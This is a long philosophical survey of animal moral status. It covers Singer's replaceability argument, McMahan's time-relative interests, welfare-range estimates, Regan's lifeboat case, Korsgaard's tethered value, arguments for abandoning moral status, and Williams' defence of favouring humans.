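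Singer concludes that such animals may be replaceable, meaning that a new animal's happy life can make up for the loss of an old one. Defenders of meat-eating have long used this idea. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. Singer answers that this could not justify factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. He also points out that most farmland can feed more people if it grows plants for them to eat instead of being used to produce meat. So anyone who thinks it good to create happy people has a reason to oppose most meat production.

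It is also unclear which animals are replaceable. In a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed with the philosopher Lori Gruen that no clear line separates animals that have an interest in their future from those that don't. He mentioned studies in which scrub jays seem to anticipate the future. He had come to think that this ability is a matter of degree, and that the wrongness of killing should vary with it.

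The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why persons are not replaceable too. If other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, he argued, the preferences of a newly created person should be able to do the same. Singer replies that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not good in itself. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this account, a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. But everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so the account implies that it would be wrong to have even a very happy child. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding that some things, such as happiness, are good whether or not they satisfy a preference.

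In *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this addition brings Hart's problem back. If the happiness in a new child's life can outweigh the child's own frustrated desires, then enough happiness in new lives could also outweigh a murdered woman's desire to live. If happiness can never outweigh frustrated desires, it is again wrong to have children. This is a serious problem for Singer's theory of killing. His later move to hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure and the absence of pain, doesn't solve it. But the principle of equal consideration doesn't depend on his theory of killing. Someone can give like interests equal weight and also hold that nobody may kill a person to replace her.

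### Time-relative interests

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different explanation of why death is usually worse for a person than for an animal. Many philosophers think that death is bad for someone because it takes away good life that she would otherwise have had. If nothing else mattered, it would be worst to die immediately after beginning to exist, and a fetus would suffer a greater misfortune in dying than a woman of twenty. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, finds this deeply implausible. He proposes that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future benefit or harm depends on two things:

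- how great the benefit or harm would be when it happened
- how closely the individual now is connected to itself at that time, mainly through such things as memories, lasting beliefs and traits, and desires that it later satisfies.

The second factor comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagined a surgeon who transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into two different bodies. Two people wake up. They are not the same person as each other, so they can't both be the original man. Yet the original man seems to keep most of what he wanted from survival. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about their future because of their psychological connections to it, not because of identity itself. These connections can be stronger or weaker, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

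A simple way to combine the two factors is to multiply them. Suppose a woman's death deprives her of 40 points of well-being and a cow's death deprives it of 10. If the woman's connection to her future is 0.8 and the cow's is 0.1, the woman's interest in living has a strength of 32 and the cow's a strength of 1. The woman loses four times as much well-being, but her interest in living is 32 times as strong. These numbers are invented, and McMahan does not say how much weight each factor should get.

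The second factor affects how strong an interest is, not how much an interest of that strength should count. This account therefore avoids the double counting that critics find in Kagan's view, even though the woman's richer mind increases both factors. The second factor also applies to humans. A newborn baby has only a weak connection to its future, so its present interest in living is weak too. A unitarian can accept this account of interests without accepting McMahan's ranking of persons above animals.

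A cow in pain now doesn't need any connection to its future for the pain to be bad. That is why McMahan's account discounts an animal's loss through death but not its present suffering. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, tests the account on two animals that will soon die painlessly unless someone treats them:

- The first animal would suffer moderately for a few days. It would then live for five years without feeling much either way, followed by ten very happy years.
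- The second animal would be moderately happy for a few days. It would then live for five years without feeling much either way, followed by a few weeks of intense suffering before it died.

Since the account discounts the distant future, it can imply that the first animal should be left to die and the second should be saved. McMahan accepts that the second result seems wrong. To avoid it, he adds a principle that many people accept about having children, that there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but little or no reason to create a happy one. If this also applies to prolonging an animal's life, the second animal's later misery counts in full, so it is better not to save the animal. The first case is harder, because the account may still favour letting an animal die when it has some connection to its future. McMahan admits that this is implausible, "but it is not highly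 implausible".

The account has more ordinary results when an animal will survive regardless of what anyone decides. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes a horse that needs surgery now to prevent months of horrible suffering in five years. The surgery would be followed by two painful weeks. McMahan says the owner should choose the surgery. The horse will still be alive in five years either way, and it will then have a strong interest in not suffering.

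McMahan's account gives some support to eating meat only from humanely raised animals, since it implies that an animal's death is a smaller misfortune. But the animals still lose a great deal. Farmers usually kill beef cattle at about three years old, though they can live for thirty years or more, and pigs at about six months, though they can live for about fifteen years. McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals have no connection to their future. Even the pleasure a pig would get from eating over the next month might outweigh the extra pleasure people get from choosing pork over a vegetarian meal. Andy Lamey, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, uses the same account to argue that death can harm even animals with no desires about the future, so killing them needs a justification.

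The strength of interests can't fully explain why killing is wrong, though. McMahan gives the example of a man who has one day to live and will spend it lying in bed. His interest in living through that day may be weak, but killing him would be a serious wrong. McMahan says it would violate the respect owed to him as an autonomous person, which goes beyond equal consideration of interests. Singer could appeal to the man's desire to live, but that doesn't help if the man doesn't care whether he lives.

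### Capacity for welfare

To apply Singer's principle, people need some idea of how much different animals can feel. Philosophers call this an animal's capacity for welfare, or how well or badly things can go for it. Capacity for welfare differs from moral status. For example, a unitarian can believe that a shrimp feels far less than a human and still give equal weight to equal amounts of feeling.

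In 2023 Rethink Priorities published estimates for eleven kinds of farmed animals. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, discusses the methods in *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The team estimated each animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time, and set the human range at 1. These are some of the results:

| Animal | Middle estimate | 90% range |
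|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

Nobody can measure directly how strongly a pig feels pain, so the team looked for indirect evidence. They searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might be linked to the strength of an animal's feelings, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. They used several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges, because there is no agreement on which traits matter or how much. They then adjusted the results for the chance that the animal has no feelings, and combined the models.

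If an animal's range divides evenly between good and bad feelings, the middle estimate for pigs means that the worst pain a pig can feel is about half as bad as the worst a human can feel. A pig's toothache still counts the same as a farmer's if the two are equally intense. The figures don't measure how much it matters to save a pig's life, because that also depends on how long and how good its life would be and, if McMahan is right, how closely the pig is connected to its future.

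The estimates are very uncertain. The top of the pig's range is about 200 times the bottom, and the shrimp's runs from zero to slightly more than a human's. Even these ranges depend on the team's assumption that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which could be wrong. If knowledge and friendship also make a life better, the gap between humans and most animals would probably be larger. The link between the traits and the strength of feelings is also partly guesswork, since an animal could have few of the traits and still feel intense pain. The middle estimates are therefore too rough to settle close cases. They are more useful for challenging the assumption that a chicken can hardly suffer, since anyone who holds it would need some reason to think the true figure is close to zero.

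### Interests that differ in kind

Singer's principle gives equal weight to like interests. Hopster thinks it is plausible but may rarely apply, because the interests of different species may seldom be alike. Humans form close bonds with their children, can suffer terribly when a child dies, and can feel regret. Green sea turtles live alone, do not care for their young and probably feel nothing as complicated as regret. It is hard to say how much turtle suffering would equal a parent's grief. Hopster argues that if there is no answer, equal consideration has no clear meaning here, and people may often be able to give human interests special consideration without being speciesist.

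His example shows that some comparisons are very difficult, and the wide ranges in the Rethink Priorities estimates support this. But grief is an unusually hard case. A burn, a broken bone or a lack of air may feel much more alike across species, at least among mammals. Hopster himself interprets Singer as saying that pain and pleasure are fairly easy to compare, while other interests may not be. Many of the worst harms on farms and in laboratories involve pain, fear and confinement, so the principle could still apply to much of what people do to animals.

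People also have to make difficult comparisons between different kinds of human suffering. A hospital with a limited budget may have to choose between treating depression and replacing hips, and its managers make rough estimates of how bad each condition is for the patients. Singer asks for nothing more exact. He says that like suffering should count equally "insofar as rough comparisons can be made".

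If nobody can compare a human interest with a turtle's, nobody can know that the human interest is greater, so the difficulty of comparing them gives no reason to favour humans. Justifying a preference for humans would require showing that human interests are usually stronger, and Hopster suggests one way to do so. Humans inherit science, art and institutions built up over many generations, which may make their lives richer than those of other animals. This could explain why a human loses more by dying. But as he points out, showing that human interests count for more than like interests of animals would take a further argument.

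### Humans who have less to lose

If death is worse for beings with plans and a sense of their own future, newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive impairments may lose less by dying than some animals do. Singer accepts that the same rule must apply to humans and animals, and says that if animals are replaceable, so are "humans at a similar mental level". He imagines parents who have a clone of their child made as a source of organs. The clone's mind never develops beyond an infant's, and it lives happily until surgeons painlessly kill it. He argues that anyone who defends eating meat by saying that animals are replaceable will find it hard to condemn this practice without favouring humans simply for being human.

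The clones horrify most people, and many take this reaction as proof that Singer's account is wrong. According to McMahan, people vilified Singer for his claims about fetuses and newborn infants, not for his claims about animals. Singer replies that consistency leaves no better option. In *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009), he uses the species-overlap argument to conclude that people should give up the belief that all human lives have equal value and replace it with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

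His position concerns how much a being loses by dying, so it is less harsh than it may sound. A severely impaired woman's pain counts exactly as much as a professor's equal pain, whereas on Kagan's view it might not. Her family's grief counts too, as does the fear other people would feel if doctors could kill patients like her. But these considerations protect her partly for the sake of others, and they give little protection to someone with no family whose death nobody would hear about.

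One could also reply that a society may choose to protect all humans equally, even if some of them have no stronger claim to life than certain animals. Treating someone better than morality requires is not always unfair to those who don't get the same treatment. A society could then give all humans equal legal protection without believing that every human life has equal value. This reply would not satisfy people who think the impaired woman has a right to that protection and doesn't receive it merely out of generosity.

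Singer's view has a similar difficulty when nobody's life is in danger. Suppose a single pill could give normal human intelligence to either a pig or a woman whose mental abilities are no greater than the pig's. Either would benefit equally, and the choice would affect nobody else. Equal consideration gives no reason to choose the woman. Many people would choose her anyway, because they think the pill would cure her of a disability, while the pig has nothing wrong with it. A defender of Singer has to say that this difference doesn't matter in itself.

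## The view that no animal ranks above another

Singer gives similar interests equal weight and then adds them up, so a large enough benefit to others can justify harming an individual, human or animal. Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard also reject ranking humans above animals, but they reject adding up interests too. Benjamin Sachs and Oscar Horta would stop using the concept of moral status altogether, which would leave no status to rank.

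### Equal inherent value

Regan's view, set out in his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, rests on the idea of a subject of a life. A set of teaching notes, *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, describes this as a conscious creature that has wants, beliefs, memories, expectations and ends of its own, and whose welfare matters to it. Abbate writes in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that the class includes at least every normal mammal over the age of one. Regan holds that every subject of a life has inherent value, which doesn't depend on how pleasant its experiences are or how useful it is to others. On his view, inherent value has no degrees, so a lonely invalid, a popular surgeon and a pig all have it equally.

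Regan concludes that every subject of a life has a right to respectful treatment. In a passage reproduced by the National Humanities Center (2011), he says that nobody may treat such a being as a resource, and that no sum of benefits to others can justify intentionally harming it. His view is close to Kant's, but Kant thought that only moral agents (beings who can apply impartial principles to their own decisions) had a right to respect, while Regan extends the right to subjects of a life who can't do this.

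Regan (2012), in *Speciesism, Dominionism and the Last Frontier of Social Justice*, defends this extension against the philosopher Carl Cohen, who argued that human suffering counts for more because humans can make moral choices. Regan uses an example from *The Wizard of Oz*. Dorothy can make moral choices and her dog Toto can't, so she has an interest in following her conscience that he lacks. But Regan argues that if they are in equal pain, this difference has no bearing on whose pain matters more, just as a woman's address has no bearing on how clever she is. This reply is convincing about pain but less so about killing, because the ability to run one's own life may well affect how strong a right to life should be.

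In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Regan used slavery to explain how he differs from Singer. A utilitarian can condemn slavery only for its consequences, so she has to accept it if it has the best consequences. Regan thinks slavery is wrong whatever the consequences, and he says the same of harmful experiments on animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay with the same title as his book, Regan (1985) calls for an end to all animal use in science, to commercial animal farming, including traditional farms, and to commercial and sport hunting and trapping. The legal scholar Gary Francione also wants to abolish animal use, but he requires only that an animal be sentient.

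Regan's sharp line between subjects of a life and everything else is open to question, because memory and expectation develop gradually in a child and vary gradually between species. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* examines the common objection that it is arbitrary to grant a status to beings with a certain degree of some capacity and refuse it to those with slightly less. Regan could answer, as a unitarian might answer Kagan, that all that matters is whether things can go well or badly for someone. But then sentience would seem to be enough, and it would be unclear why memory and expectation are among his criteria. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane does treat sentience as enough, and gives equal rights to all sentient beings.

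### The lifeboat

Much of the criticism of Regan concerns one example. Four normal adult humans and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four of them, and all five will die unless one goes overboard. Regan thinks it should be the dog. He argues as follows:

1. All five have an equal right not to be harmed, but one of them will have to die if any are to live.
2. When the possible harms are unequal, the individual who would suffer the greatest harm has priority, however many others would each suffer a lesser one.
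3. Death harms a subject of a life by taking away its opportunities for satisfaction, so the harm depends on how many opportunities it loses and how varied they are.
4. A normal adult human loses more of these than a dog does.
5. So the dog should go overboard.

Regan calls the rule in step 2 the worse-off principle. Under his separate rule for equal harms, people should harm the few rather than the many. But when harms are unequal, the number of individuals harmed makes no difference. *Regan Answered*, a utilitarian critique, quotes him as saying that "the million dogs should be thrown overboard and the four humans saved". In his letter, Regan added that a million humans should be thrown overboard to save one dog if death would harm each of them less than it would harm the dog.

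The table compares his rule with simply adding up the losses. It uses invented numbers, in which a human who dies usually loses 50 points of future satisfaction and a dog loses 5. The humans in the last row have very little future satisfaction to lose.

| Who could survive | Regan's rule saves | Adding up losses saves |
|---|---|---|
| One human (loses 50) or one dog (loses 5) | The human | The human |
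| One human (loses 50) or a million dogs (lose 5 each) | The human | The dogs |
| One dog (loses 5) or a million humans (lose 4 each) | The dog | The humans |

Regan ignores numbers because he thinks each individual's loss should be weighed against each other individual's, not against a group's combined loss. No single dog loses as much as the human does, and nobody suffers the million losses together. This reasoning has some appeal, but it leads to trouble even when no animals are involved. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person who would lose 50 points or a million people who would each lose 49. By the definition Abbate quotes from Regan, two harms are comparable only if they reduce welfare equally, so the rescuer would have to let the million die. Regan could count 49 and 50 as near enough to equal, but he would then have to say how large the gap must be before the number of people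 stops mattering, and it is hard to see where he could draw that line.

### Whether Regan's verdict is a ranking

Tom Regan holds that all subjects of a life have equal inherent worth, yet in his lifeboat case the dog is always the one to drown, which seems odd if it is the humans' equal. In *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, Edwards argues that Regan abandons his own principles in this case, and that he is right to do so because subjects of a life do not have equal worth.

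Regan replies that individuals can have equal inherent value even though their lives differ in value to them. *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas* (Michael, 1997) similarly distinguishes equality as equal treatment from equality as equally valuable lives. Regan applies his distinction to humans too. He says that an untimely death harms a woman in the prime of life more than it harms her senile mother, and few people would conclude that the mother has a lower moral status. However, if the lifeboat held five humans, including the mother, his rule would require throwing her overboard, which many people would find harder to accept than the death of the dog.

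The case of the million humans also supports Regan, since no one who ranked humans above dogs would let a million people drown to save one dog. His rule compares losses rather than ranking beings. Singer likewise compares losses when he explains why the tenant should be saved before her dog, although he would also consider how many individuals are affected.

The comparison of lives became more troublesome in Regan's preface to the 2004 edition of his book. The critic Steve Sapontzis had argued that dogs have as many sources of satisfaction as people do. Regan answered that rational beings have a higher source of satisfaction in thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate objects that some people, many of them women, find more satisfaction in acting from sympathy and attachment than in applying impartial principles. On Regan's account, their lives would seem to be worth less. Abbate considers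 the reply that every rational person can reason impartially, and that studies disagree about whether women and men differ much in moral reasoning. But people who can reason impartially don't necessarily find it satisfying.

Abbate's other objection is that a rule protecting those with the most opportunities for the higher satisfactions will favour the privileged, because oppressed people have fewer of these opportunities. This objection doesn't depend on any claim about women. If one place in the boat were left for either a wealthy lawyer or a cleaner who had never had the chance of an education, the cleaner's poverty would count against her. Abbate concludes that Regan should stop comparing the value of lives. That would protect the cleaner, but it would also remove his reason for sacrificing the dog, and the passengers might have to draw lots. Regan could instead drop the claim about moral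 satisfaction, which looks chosen to make sure that the dog loses, and keep his verdict by appealing only to large differences that have nothing to do with injustice, such as a human's longer life expectancy.

Singer had raised a different problem in his January 1985 review of Regan's book in The New York Review of Books. If people may drown a dog to save humans, he suggested, it is hard to see why they may not experiment on one. Regan answered in his letter that the dog in the boat already faces the same danger as everyone else, while researchers force a danger on animals that would otherwise be safe. Singer replied by imagining a deadly virus that has infected both dogs and humans. Scientists can find a cure only through experiments that kill some of the patients. The dogs are already in danger and nobody has coerced them, so Regan's answer would seem to allow the experiments. Since numbers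 don't count on Regan's view, it would even require experimenting on a million dogs before one human. Singer also cited the philosopher Dale Jamieson's point that nobody asks who fell in and who was pushed before deciding whom to pull out of the water.

Regan has a better answer, which he touches on in his letter when he complains that laboratories treat animals as mere resources. The scientists would be using the infected dogs, because they need the dogs' bodies to get their cure, whereas the humans in the lifeboat would be just as safe if the dog had never come aboard. This distinction lets Regan forbid the experiments and still allow the dog to be put overboard, and it doesn't depend on how anyone came to be in danger. But it may also require him to let every patient die, including all the dogs.

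Singer thought the dispute hardly mattered in practice. He wrote that there were good utilitarian arguments for abolishing animal experiments immediately, because the suffering avoided would be immense, the lost benefits were uncertain, and scientists would have a powerful incentive to find other methods. But these arguments depend on facts about research, and if the benefits turned out to be large and certain enough, a utilitarian would have to stop supporting abolition, while Regan would not.

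### Korsgaard on importance

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, gives a different argument about the ranking in her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018). In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) explains her "tethered" conception of value, which holds that everything important must be important to someone and everything good must be good for someone. A review of the book gives the example that coffee matters because it matters to humans, and acorns because they matter to squirrels. Anyone who says that humans are more important than squirrels therefore has to say to whom. Humans may be more important to themselves, as a mother's children are to her, but this doesn't make humans more valuable absolutely.

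Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, allows that something can be good absolutely, provided it is good from everyone's point of view, so tethered value is not the same as relativism. Humans could therefore be more important than animals, but only if, as Sebo (2019) puts it in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, they were more important to everyone, including the animals. Human good would have to matter more than a squirrel's good even from the squirrel's own point of view. Korsgaard can imagine this only if human good were the purpose of the whole world, an idea she regards as a relic of religion.

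She thinks the claim that people are more important than animals makes almost no sense, though it isn't exactly false. A claim of equal importance would presumably have the same fault, so she does not conclude that animals are just as important as people. Singer and Regan, by contrast, both think that humans and animals can be compared and are equal in some way. The practical result is similar, since people can't justify using animals by appealing to a superiority that makes no sense.

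Korsgaard also rejects two familiar claims of human superiority. One is that humans are better because they are moral. She answers that moral standards don't apply to animals, so it makes no sense to rank animals lower for failing to meet them. The other is that human lives are better because they contain art and science. She answers that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so a cow is not worse off for never having heard Bach. If she is right, her view undermines part of Kagan's argument about mice, which assumes that mice are badly off compared with people partly because they lack such things. He could still argue that mice are worse off because their lives are shorter.

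Korsgaard's account has a weak point in its use of "everyone". She says that absolute value is something everyone who can think about value must acknowledge, but as far as anyone knows, only humans can think about value in this way. A defender of the hierarchy could therefore say that human good matters more from every point of view able to judge the question. Korsgaard would probably answer that judging what is good for a squirrel means looking at things as if through the squirrel's eyes. That is a reasonable way to find out what is good for a squirrel, but she needs a further argument to show how much weight people should give it against their own good.

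### From tethered value to duties to animals

Korsgaard's further argument adapts one of Kant's. It has roughly these steps:

1. When people pursue their ends, they don't regard them as good only for themselves. They expect others not to interfere without an important reason, and even to help if necessary.
2. So they treat what is good for them as good absolutely.
3. They can't justify this by saying that their ends are valuable in themselves, because all value is tethered. They must be assuming that what is good for a creature like them is worth pursuing because it is good for that creature.
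4. Things can also be good or bad for animals.
5. So people must treat what is good for animals as good absolutely.

The first step comes from a passage in the book that *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) discusses. It adds that people needn't care about other people's projects as much as their own, but must give them basic respect.

Kant did not count animals as ends in themselves because he thought of moral laws as laws that rational beings make for themselves and one another. Korsgaard agrees that animals can't help make these laws but argues that the laws can still protect them, as a country's laws protect babies who can't vote. She distinguishes two senses in which people regard themselves as ends in themselves. In the active sense, they can make laws for themselves and others through their choices. In the passive sense, their good is worth pursuing, which requires only that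 things can be good or bad for them. Animals are ends in themselves only in the passive sense.

Korsgaard draws on Aristotle to explain why things can be good for an animal, but not in the same sense for a car. Regular oil changes are good for a car because they help it do what people built it to do, but the car has no point of view. An animal's function is to keep itself alive and reproduce, which it does partly by finding some things pleasant and others painful and acting accordingly. So it pursues its own good as an end. One objection is that evolution gives organisms no such function, since natural selection lets bodies wear out once they have reproduced. Korsgaard replies that a conscious animal identifies with its self, not with its genes or its species, and that ageing is not good for that self. People who doubt this can still accept her moral argument, which requires only that things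 can go well or badly for animals from their own point of view.

The third step is the easiest to resist. Suppose a painter expects her neighbours not to stop her painting. Korsgaard takes her to assume that her good matters, but she might assume only that they should respect the choices of a rational being. That assumption would imply nothing about animals, which are not rational in the relevant sense. Pain is a better example for Korsgaard. If the painter were trapped under a fallen beam, she would expect passers-by to care about her agony, whatever she had chosen. A dog trapped there would have the same kind of claim to their concern.

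A critic could still say that people help one another in the hope of help in return, which a dog can't be relied on to give. But the painter would expect help even from a stranger she will never meet again. Ordinary expectations about pain are therefore hard to explain without assuming that suffering matters because of what it is like for the sufferer. This makes the argument fairly strong for pain but weaker for painless death or loss of freedom.

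Korsgaard doesn't use the species-overlap argument, which she thinks mistakenly treats infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as if they were separate kinds of beings who lack reason. For her, an infant is a human at an early stage of life, and an impaired human is one who should be able to function rationally but can't. This would explain why many people would give the intelligence pill to the impaired woman and not to the pig. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) reject this kind of reasoning when people use it to give all humans moral status. They point out that every human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate, and argue that it is arbitrary to single out species as the kind that matters. Korsgaard can reply that she is talking about how an individual should function, not about which group it belongs to. But her case for animals doesn't depend on who is right,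 since being an end in itself in the passive sense doesn't require reason.

### Choosing without adding up

If all value is tethered, what is good for one creature plus what is good for another need not be good for anyone. Korsgaard therefore thinks that goods can't be added across creatures. She rejects the claim that farmers may kill animals if they replace them, because a new pig's happy life is good for the new pig but does nothing for the one that was killed. She makes a similar objection to proposals to rid nature of predators by changing wild animals, because extensive changes would produce different animals without benefiting the existing ones.

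The same idea makes emergencies difficult. Korsgaard says that she can't call one outcome better than another when they are good for different creatures. A firefighter who saved a thousand children instead of one other child would then not bring about a better outcome. Korsgaard could look for a reason to save the thousand in what the firefighter owes to each child, but she can't appeal to the total good.

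She does suggest a reason for saving a human before some animals. She thinks that selfhood comes in degrees. Repeated beatings make a dog fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating, because they have changed how it experiences the world. The more an animal's experiences build on one another in this way, the more it has a life that can go well or badly as a whole. An animal with little continuing self would lose less by dying, so people could save a human first without thinking that the human is more important. McMahan's account of interests, which relies on psychological connections, leads to much the same result.

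This proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of Korsgaard's view. To choose between the tenant and her dog, the firefighter must judge that death matters more to the tenant than to the dog. That is a comparison between creatures, even though it involves no addition. Korsgaard says only that this comparison might affect what people should do if tethered values can somehow be turned into absolute ones. She is also unsure of the conclusion, and warns against assuming that simpler minds suffer less. An animal may suffer more than a human because it doesn't know that its pain will soon be over. Because dogs learn, form attachments and recognise places, their selves may be unified enough that the difference is smaller than most people suppose.

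Her practical conclusions are firmer. She thinks people should not eat animals, even from humane farms, or use them in scientific experiments. People may keep pets and working animals only if this is compatible with the animals' own good and social institutions protect them from being wholly at their owners' mercy. So giving up the ranking does not commit her to ending every use of animals.

### Doing without moral status

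Regan and Korsgaard reject particular ways of ranking animals, but Benjamin Sachs, in *The Status of Moral Status* (2011), argues that people should stop talking about moral status at all. If a being's moral status is nothing beyond the other facts about it, he thinks people could simply state those facts. He argues that other words would also be clearer if status is a further fact, or if people who talk about it are expressing an attitude and not describing anything.

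"A pig has a lower moral status than a person" might mean that the pig's pain counts for less, that it loses less by dying, or that people may kill it to save several others. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, goes through the main uses of the term and objects to each:

- If moral status means an interest in living or a capacity for well-being, it is an arbitrary basis for deciding how to treat someone.
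- If it means only that a being deserves moral consideration, and is compatible with equal consideration, it is trivial and confusing.
- If it means that one being's interests count for more than another's equally strong interests, it has implausible consequences.

One of these consequences, Horta argues, is that if mental capacities are valuable enough to make their owner count for more, using them should take priority over being happy. A woman with a free evening would then have to spend it on difficult puzzles, even if she would enjoy a bath much more. This is a good objection to anyone who bases status on how valuable the capacities are. But others might say that a capacity affects how much someone's welfare counts without being what makes her life go well, just as a judge's office gives her rulings force without giving her a reason to issue more of them.

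Horta also describes "status monsters", beings with such superior capacities that their interests would outweigh those of everyone else put together. The name recalls Robert Nozick's utility monster, which benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A hierarchy can exclude status monsters if it has an upper limit on status, but its defenders would have to explain why the limit is exactly at the level of ordinary adult humans. Kagan accepts that some beings could rank above humans. He could say that their status would be only a few times higher, but he would need a reason for this too.

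DeGrazia and Millum concede that people can replace talk of moral status with three simpler claims: that a being has interests, that people have obligations about how to treat it, and that these obligations are based on its interests. They keep the term because it is convenient and expresses the general idea that a being matters in itself, not just for its usefulness. They say that talk of rights could not replace it, because some beings have moral status but no rights. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, mention that the concept also connects facts about a being's capacities with people's obligations to it, which helps explain why the obligations exist.

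The arguments from convenience and from mattering in itself are good reasons to keep the idea of moral standing, which is only about whether a being counts, but they do little to show that status has levels. The explanatory argument is harder to assess. If a farmer should treat a pig's infected foot, the pig's pain seems to explain why, and its status adds nothing. But suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs. The five want to live as much as he does, so interests alone don't explain why the surgeon must not kill him. Many philosophers would appeal to his status here. A sceptic about status can say he has a right not to be killed, but must still explain who has this right and why.

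DeGrazia and Millum's own theory shows that this question remains whichever word people use. They give comparable interests equal weight, as Singer does, and then add rights against being sacrificed for the greater good. Persons have these rights because they understand their lives as a continuing story. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, and sentient animals without it have none. Someone could describe this theory without mentioning moral status, and it would still protect most humans better than most animals. A medical researcher who gave up the term would have to defend an experiment by arguing that the mice lose less than the patients gain, or that mice have no right against being used, instead of saying that mice have a lower status than patients.

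## The view that humans may favour fellow humans

Korsgaard holds that whatever is important must be important to someone, so humans can't claim to be more important than animals in an absolute sense. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2008) starts from a similar idea but uses it to defend human priority. He argues that humans are more important to humans than animals are, and that they need no further reason to give one another special care.

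The view that humans may favour fellow humans differs from ranking humans above animals, because only the ranking gives an outsider a reason to put humans first. Suppose a Martian doctor has one dose of painkiller, and a woman and a dog are in equal pain. The Martian should treat the woman first if her higher status makes her pain count for more, but has no reason to favour her if only fellow humans have such a reason.

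### No cosmic point of view

Renaissance writers often celebrated humans as the most perfect beings in creation. Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but he too assumed their condition was of absolute importance. Bertrand Russell later dwelt on how small and brief human life is in a vast universe. Williams thinks Russell made the same mistake by writing as if humans had failed a test of cosmic importance, when there is no such test. Without a cosmic point of view, human life can matter only from some particular point of view, such as the human one.

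Williams argues that people who favour humans need only care more about them, not secretly believe in human superiority, as critics may suspect. Critics may also object that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white", and Williams asks what a better reason would be. He can't see how human language, literature and technology bear on eating other animals, unless it is simply better that culture should flourish than that other species should. That would bring back the cosmic point of view. People who use insecticides need not claim that the world is better with humans in it than with insects, which have evolved into a spectacular variety of forms.

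Williams makes the same reply to Singer, who thinks that killing a person is especially serious because persons are self-aware and rational. If these capacities matter because humans value them, then being human matters too, because humans also value that. In practice, people do treat being human as a reason. When they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking about the victims' abilities. Because Williams does not base priority for humans on any capacity, the species-overlap argument does not apply to his view, which includes newborn babies and severely impaired adults. His view need not extend to embryos, because a human embryo may not yet be a human being, just as a cow's embryo is not yet a cow.

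This argument works well against anyone who thinks that reason or art makes humans better in an absolute sense. It is weaker against Singer's view of pain, which doesn't depend on a cosmic scale of value. A burnt dog minds its burns even if no such scale exists, so Singer can still ask why people should care less about them than about a person's equally painful burns.

Williams responds by questioning the impartial standpoint. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows of all suffering and takes it all on equally, and they ask people to correct their biases by thinking as this observer would. Williams argues that taking on so much suffering would be unendurable even for a few seconds, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. He concludes that caring more about some suffering than other suffering is a condition of staying sane, not a prejudice.

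Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that Williams has left out happiness, which the observer would also take into account. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that the world's joys might be little consolation. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would torture one child to death to create a world in which everyone ends up happy, and Alyosha says no. But even if Grau is right about what the observer would feel, people can be fair without feeling everything. A nurse in a crowded emergency ward can't feel every patient's pain, but she can still treat the worst cases first instead of her friends.

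### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with stories about visitors from space. He thinks that if they came to eat humans, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and people should simply defend themselves. He then supposes that the aliens are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, so they plan to rid humans painlessly of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Finally, he supposes that these fair-minded aliens have studied human history and decided that the prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

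Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to side with the aliens. Williams does not see how they could be sure that any reluctance to do so was not one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left, he says, is "Which side are you on?" The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks people already act on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They seldom need to state it, because no other animal on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

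Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers that people should reject "tribal instincts" and take the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but he would accept the verdict if there really were none. Savulescu says that self-interest could make it rational to resist even if morality required people to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether someone who rejects species loyalty could resist on moral grounds.

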